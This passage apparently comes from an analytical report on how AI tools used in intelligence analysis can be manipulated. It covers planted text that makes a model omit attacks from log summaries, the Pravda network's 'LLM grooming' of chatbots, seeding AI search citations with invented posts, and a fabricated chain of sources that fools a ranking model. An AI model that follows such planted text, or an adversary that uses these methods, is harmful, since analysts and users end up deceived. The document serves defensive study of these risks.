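Summaries were by far the most vulnerable. According to Pandey and Bhujang, the undefended model usually failed by leaving the attack out, playing it down or concluding that no action was necessary, and rarely by explicitly labeling it benign. A program that checked only for explicit labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

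This is useful evidence that planted text can make a summary omit something true, which few other researchers have measured. The scoring is somewhat unclear because it counts omissions, softened descriptions and benign verdicts together. The paper's one example also contains an explicit benign label, although the reported rate of such labels is zero. There was also no test without the added text. The obfuscated payloads are a rough substitute, because they went into the same kinds of entries and never changed a summary, so the model seems to have left out very few attacks on its own.

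The results probably understate one danger for intelligence work. The model left log entries out of its summaries even when they contained recognizable signs of an attack, such as database commands typed into a web form. A chat between brokers about crates would give a model much weaker grounds for rejecting a planted verdict. In other ways, the results may overstate the danger. The same author wrote the planted text and the evidence, in a single entry, and it is harder to make a model ignore somebody else's document. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is also several generations old.

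Pandey and Bhujang also found that older research was a poor guide to this model. They built a simulated analyst from published results, which predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92 percent of the time on undefended classification, but the real rate was zero. The simulation also underestimated how well context manipulation would work against the defenses, so relying on old success rates can lead an agency to overestimate some attacks and underestimate others.

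### The Pravda network

The most relevant field evidence concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 sites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports 150 sites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

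The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of text so that models absorb or retrieve it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33.55 percent of the time, debunked them 48.22 percent of the time and gave no answer the rest of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025). Sadeghi, who wrote the audit with Isis Blachez, still argues that the network aimed to reach the models.

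In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got very different results. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claims, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, mostly to warn that the claims were unverified or disputed. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation.

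They propose that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published very little. The prompts support this idea:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers referring to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's specific claims | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims matching the network's stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

There were only three prompts about widely debunked claims, and nearly all the references came from Copilot, so the table is better evidence about Copilot than about chatbots in general.

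The two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, and an article in Lawfare describes some chatbot errors as accidental and others as caused by deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void artificially. A network that publishes millions of articles will also fill many voids, whether or not anyone planned it.

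The data-void explanation is reassuring for the general public, who seldom ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects, but intelligence analysts ask such questions all the time. For example, few reliable sources will have written about which firm supplies machine tools to a particular shipyard. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about the cause, an analyst using a similar chatbot is much more exposed than their 5 percent figure suggests.

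The developers of TildeOpen, a European language model, removed the network's domains from their training data. An agency could also remove them from its search collection, but it may need the articles as evidence of what Russia is promoting. It could instead keep the articles in a separate collection, so that they don't distract analysts from other documents.

### Malware, planted posts and search spam

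In 2026, SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported on Gaslight, malware that targets AI-assisted analysis. Security analysts study malware much as intelligence analysts study captured documents, and Gaslight is a close parallel to the intelligence case in one respect, since its author expects a model to read it. But Gaslight's attempt to manipulate the model is overt, so it doesn't add to the evidence that covert text works.

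Manipulation of public AI search is less directly relevant but easier to measure. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept, published articles about it on nine public platforms and questioned ten AI search services daily. Eight of the ten cited the articles within seven days. The researchers repeated the test with an invented product and with an opinion on an already widely discussed subject.

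| Subject | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing them after the first citation | Answers repeating their distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only services that had already cited the articles. Across all three subjects over the full week, 17.5 percent of answers cited an article and 7.5 percent repeated a detail. The weak results for the opinion fit the data-void explanation, because existing coverage gave the services other pages to use. The subjects also differed in other ways, so coverage may not be the only cause.

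The choice of platform affected citation more than the number of articles the researchers published. In matched tests on obscure places, one article on a platform that the services often cited was cited sooner than an equivalent article elsewhere. On the less-cited platforms, the best result took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even with 40 posts. An adversary would need to know which sites an agency collects from, but that may be easy to guess for public sources.

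Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles after the measurements on day 11, but some services kept citing them until the test ended on day 15. An intelligence archive may keep documents for years, so it could hold a deleted page long after anyone could check the original.

Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers*, reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, and that enforcement is difficult. The change suggests that Google takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't protect collections that an agency searches with its own tools.

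The earlier finding that deployed AI search filters out traditional spam but not text aimed at the language model comes from a 2026 study by P. Chen, Hong and colleagues, which *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* cites. A different team tested the 13 models. An agency shouldn't assume that its own retriever also filters out traditional spam. Google has fought spammers for decades, but a retriever built from a free embedding model may have no filter to stop even a page that simply repeats the query.

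### Does corroboration still protect the analyst?

The view that covert manipulation is ordinary deception assumes that analysts check sources against one another, which works only if the sources' errors are independent.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the trading company is a front, and each independent document that describes it as an ordinary trader halves those odds. Three such documents give:

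odds of a front = 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

This is a probability of about 11 percent. If the company secretly wrote all three documents, they deserve at most the weight of one. The odds are then 1/2, a probability of 33 percent, so the analyst is far too confident that the company is honest.

A ranking model can cause a similar problem even when the documents have different authors. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of corrupting each source became a 1 in 125 chance of corrupting all three, because the sources were independent. If a trick of wording works on the ranker one time in five and the adversary uses it in three documents, the chance that all three rise together could be as high as one in five.

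Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that recent models give weight to apparent corroboration. The manipulation succeeded more often as the researchers added distinct sources that supported the false recommendation, but repeating one source made no difference. The older models in Schuster and colleagues' tests did worse, giving more weight to a second copy of a table than to a second supporting source. But an adversary who can invent several sources can exploit the recent models' behaviour, and the promotional network that Tang and colleagues studied has hundreds of accounts posing as news outlets or experts.

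The most effective attack in the experiment used a false authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and a trained analyst who traced the references would find that all three had the same origin. Traditional tradecraft is useful as long as the analyst opens the documents instead of relying on a summary in which three sources appear to agree.

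Having a second model check the answer might also help. A separate model that didn't know about the attacks rated the credibility of manipulated answers at 0.39 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.79 for answers where the attack had failed. The models that wrote the manipulated answers rated them much more favorably than an outside judge did, so a model shouldn't check its own answers.

Corroboration is much less useful against suppression, and can even make the damage worse. If the supplier hides invoice A, the customs brokers' chat becomes the only document linking the supplier to the shipyard. An analyst who follows the rules will mark the chat as unconfirmed and may set it aside, even though it is genuine and the adversary never altered it.

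All of this assumes that analysts will check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgment points the other way. In a recent medical example, researchers from Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested how doctors react when a language model suggests a disease that doesn't exist. Yamashita (2026) reports in a Japanese ITmedia article that 44 percent of the trainee doctors believed the suggestion.

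Experienced researchers can make the same mistake. Smithsonian magazine describes a project in which scientists published fake papers about an invented disease, and chatbots began to present the disease as real. Some other scientists cited the papers, apparently without reading them, although at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

Neither example involved intelligence analysts, who may do better because ICD 203 requires them to describe the quality of their sources. But analysts can only assess the documents they are shown. Analysts who want to confirm a finding independently of the ranker should have at least one piece of evidence from a source the ranker did not influence, such as a satellite image or a plain keyword search sorted by date. The keyword search may still return planted documents, but their wording will give them no advantage beyond matching the search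 terms.
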